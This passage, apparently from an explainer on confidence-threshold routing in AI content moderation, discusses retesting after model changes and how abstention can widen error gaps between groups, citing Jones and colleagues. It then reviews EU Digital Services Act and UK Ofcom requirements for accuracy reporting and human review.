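| Steady | Down | Steady | Reviewers copy the model, or it does better on hard posts |
| Steady | Steady | Up | New confident errors, such as insults in new slang |

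Several causes can produce the same pattern, so someone still has to read the posts.

Appeals are harder to interpret because a simpler appeal form should increase the number of successful appeals but lower the success rate. If the success rate and the number of successful appeals per 1,000 removals both rise, the model is probably removing more acceptable posts.

### Retesting after a change

A threshold is valid only for the model, prompt and policy the platform tested it with. Even sending posts in batches changed the confidence figures in Reiter and colleagues' experiment. Before any change goes live, the platform should run the new version on its stored labelled posts and compare the results with the old version's. If the policy has changed, people need to relabel the affected posts first.

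Only the posts on which the old and new versions of the model disagree show which is more accurate. Suppose they disagree on 40 of 1,000 randomly chosen posts, and the new version is right on 25 of the 40. If the two were equally accurate, the new version would do at least this well about 8% of the time, so the evidence of an improvement is weak. Even if accuracy hasn't changed, the platform has to choose the confidence threshold again, because the new version's confidence scores may be distributed differently. The platform also has to retest any error rate it has promised.

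A model that another company hosts can change without warning, as Perspective's scores did. To detect such changes, a platform can run the same 200 posts through its system every day at a temperature of zero and look for large differences from the previous day's results.

### When the average hides a group

The audit can report a steady 3.3% while the model fails badly on one group's posts. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 daily posts are in a dialect the model understands poorly, and its errors on them are mostly confident. In this invented case, only 20 of the dialect posts are escalated, and only 5 of those are errors:

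| | Posts | Errors without review | Automated decisions | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect | 500 | 100 (20.0%) | 480 | 95 (19.8%) |
| Other posts | 9,500 | 415 (4.4%) | 9,020 | 220 (2.4%) |
| All posts | 10,000 | 515 (5.2%) | 9,500 | 315 (3.3%) |

Escalation nearly halves the error rate for other posts but barely changes it for dialect posts. The model was 4.6 times as likely to be wrong on a dialect post as on any other before escalation, and is 8 times as likely among the decisions that remain automated. The weekly audit would include only about 18 dialect posts. A separate sample of 50 dialect posts would easily reveal the gap, since it would contain about 10 errors, compared with about one in 50 other posts.

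Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that real classifiers behave this way. They trained models on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, then raised the confidence threshold step by step. They divided each dataset into groups by correct label and by a feature that models tend to use as a shortcut. For CivilComments, a set of 448,000 online comments labelled for toxicity, they trained a BERT model, and the feature was whether the comment mentions Christianity.

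Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more. On CivilComments, accuracy for the group with the most errors sometimes rose and sometimes fell. The gains were small except when the model decided very few comments, too few for a reliable estimate. On a set of sentence pairs, every group benefited, but unequally. When the model decided only the half of the pairs it was most confident about, the error rate fell from 35% to 25% for the worst group and from 23% to 5% for the next worst. On photographs of celebrities, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more.

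The team also built a comparison that matched the real classifiers' numbers of right and wrong decisions at every threshold but spread those decisions across the groups at random. The worst groups did substantially better in this comparison than with the classifiers, so abstaining had widened the gaps between groups.

Raising the confidence threshold can make a model less accurate on the groups where it already does worst, because those groups have an unusually large share of confident errors. Jones and colleagues give each decision a margin, which is the model's confidence if the decision is right and minus that confidence if it is wrong. Confidence is scaled so that an even split counts as zero. Raising the threshold removes the decisions with margins near zero. For a broad family of symmetric distributions, they prove that this raises a group's accuracy if it was at least 50% before and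 lowers it otherwise. For example, if a group's margins follow a normal distribution with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the model is right on 31% of the group's items. With a threshold of 1, it is right on only 18% of the items it still decides.

A model that is 95% accurate overall can be less than 50% accurate on posts where a shortcut it learned fails. For example, if most comments about Christianity in its training data were harmless, the model might treat any mention of the religion as a sign that a comment is harmless and confidently pass insults aimed at Christians.

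Training the models to minimize the loss of whichever group had the highest loss shrank the gaps between groups at full coverage, and the worst group's accuracy then improved consistently as coverage fell. But this method needs group labels during training, so a platform that only writes prompts can't use it. Setting a higher threshold for the affected group helps little when the model makes errors with high confidence. A clearer definition or a better model for the group's dialect may work, and until then the platform can stop the model from acting alone on some of the group's posts.

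Current language models are much larger than BERT and may behave differently, but the risk probably remains. This is because deferral widened the gap between dialects in Mozannar and Sontag's test, and language models' stated confidence was less reliable in African languages than in English. Neither experiment measured how gaps between groups change as a current model abstains from more moderation decisions, so a platform should calculate selective risk for each group at the threshold it uses.

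### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to publish figures they can't obtain without human checks. Under Article 15, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, platforms must report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, along with any safeguards. Small firms are exempt unless they run a very large platform. The European Commission says these reports have been due at least once a year since February 2024.

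The law doesn't define accuracy, and Wei and colleagues point out that it also doesn't specify which data or labels to use. The example platform could truthfully report that its model is right on 94.9% of all posts or on 96.7% of the posts it decides alone. It could also report that the model flags 90% of violations, or that 36% of its flags are correct.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced standard templates for transparency reports under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). The German research institute HIIG criticises DSA reports for giving unlinked figures for moderation decisions, complaints and automatic deletions, which makes it hard to work out, for example, how often users successfully challenge automatic deletions. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* adds that counting a system's actions can never reveal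 its mistakes, because someone has to judge whether the actions were right.

The same chapter of the law, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Due diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, also sets duties toward individual users. Under Article 17, a platform that restricts a post must normally give the user its reasons and disclose any use of automation in finding the post or deciding on it. If the model flagged the post, the platform must therefore disclose this even when a human reviewer made the decision to remove it. Most of the model's automated decisions leave posts up, and Article 17 doesn't require a statement of reasons for those.

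Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain about a decision. Platforms may not decide these complaints by automation alone, and qualified staff must supervise the process. A second model therefore can't settle a complaint by itself, even if its confidence is 0.99. If reviewers on the example platform handle 40 complaints and 50 audit posts a day, 410 of their 500 daily reviews remain for escalated posts.

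Article 42 requires very large platforms to break down their accuracy indicators by official EU language. This breakdown could show that a model works well in German and badly in Maltese, but not that it fails on a dialect of German.

### Ofcom's codes in the United Kingdom

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 leaves much of the detail to codes of practice from Ofcom, the communications regulator. The clearest measure on human review recommends that certain services use hash matching to find copies of known intimate images shared without consent. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) says human moderators should review "an appropriate proportion" of what the technology detects. Providers should also check at least every six months whether the balance between false matches and missed images is still right, and keep a written record.

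This measure came into force on 30 September 2026, according to Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*. On 26 October, Ofcom opened investigations into two adult services, its first under the related enforcement programme. Services may use an equally effective alternative to hash matching.

Ofcom sets no minimum percentage for human review, but its *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) recommends more review when the technology is less reliable or its results differ from expectations. It allows less review when the provider has good reason to trust the matches and waiting for a person would keep harmful images online. For quality assurance, it suggests that people recheck a sample of both automated and human decisions. It also says providers will probably need to review content the technology did not detect, which they can find through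 user reports or stratified sampling.

Hash matching is a much narrower task than applying a written policy to a post. On 16 November 2026, Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2026) went beyond hash matching and recommended technology that can detect child sexual abuse images nobody has identified before. This technology can't rely on a list of known files, so it has to classify each image, and the result may be uncertain. Murray, the minister responsible, presented the new code to Parliament the same day (*Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, 2026). Parliament has 40 days to object, and the measures take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues them, so they were not in force in early December.

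In 2025, Ofcom proposed measures against fraud and illegal suicide content, and it plans to consult in spring 2027 on using proactive technology for a wider range of harms. SCL's *Ofcom’s Proactive Technology Measures* objects that an automated system has access only to the post and perhaps other platform data, whereas guilt often depends on facts from elsewhere.

### What routing contributes to compliance

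Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* summarises a warning from the EU's data protection supervisor. Many automated systems have no explicit way to pass unusual cases to people, so nobody should expect them to recognise when to do so. Confidence-based routing provides such a mechanism, but it works only if the unusual case lowers the model's confidence. It meets only part of the duties described above:

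| Duty or recommendation | What routing provides | What the platform still needs |
|---|---|---|
| DSA: report accuracy and possible error rate | An estimate, if confidence is well calibrated | Random audits that include posts the model left up |
| DSA: disclose automation to users | A record of which decisions were automatic | A statement of reasons, including for posts the model flagged and a person removed |
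| DSA: no complaints decided by automation alone | Nothing, since routing happens before the complaint | Qualified staff with time to handle complaints |
| Ofcom: human review of detected images | A way to choose the uncertain matches | Checks of confident matches and undetected images, with regular written reviews |

A platform can prepare for audits by storing the verdict, confidence and threshold for every decision, along with the versions of the model, prompt and policy. It should also record whether a person reviewed the post and whether that person could see the model's verdict. If a regulator or a user later questions a removal, the platform can use these records to establish how it made the decision.
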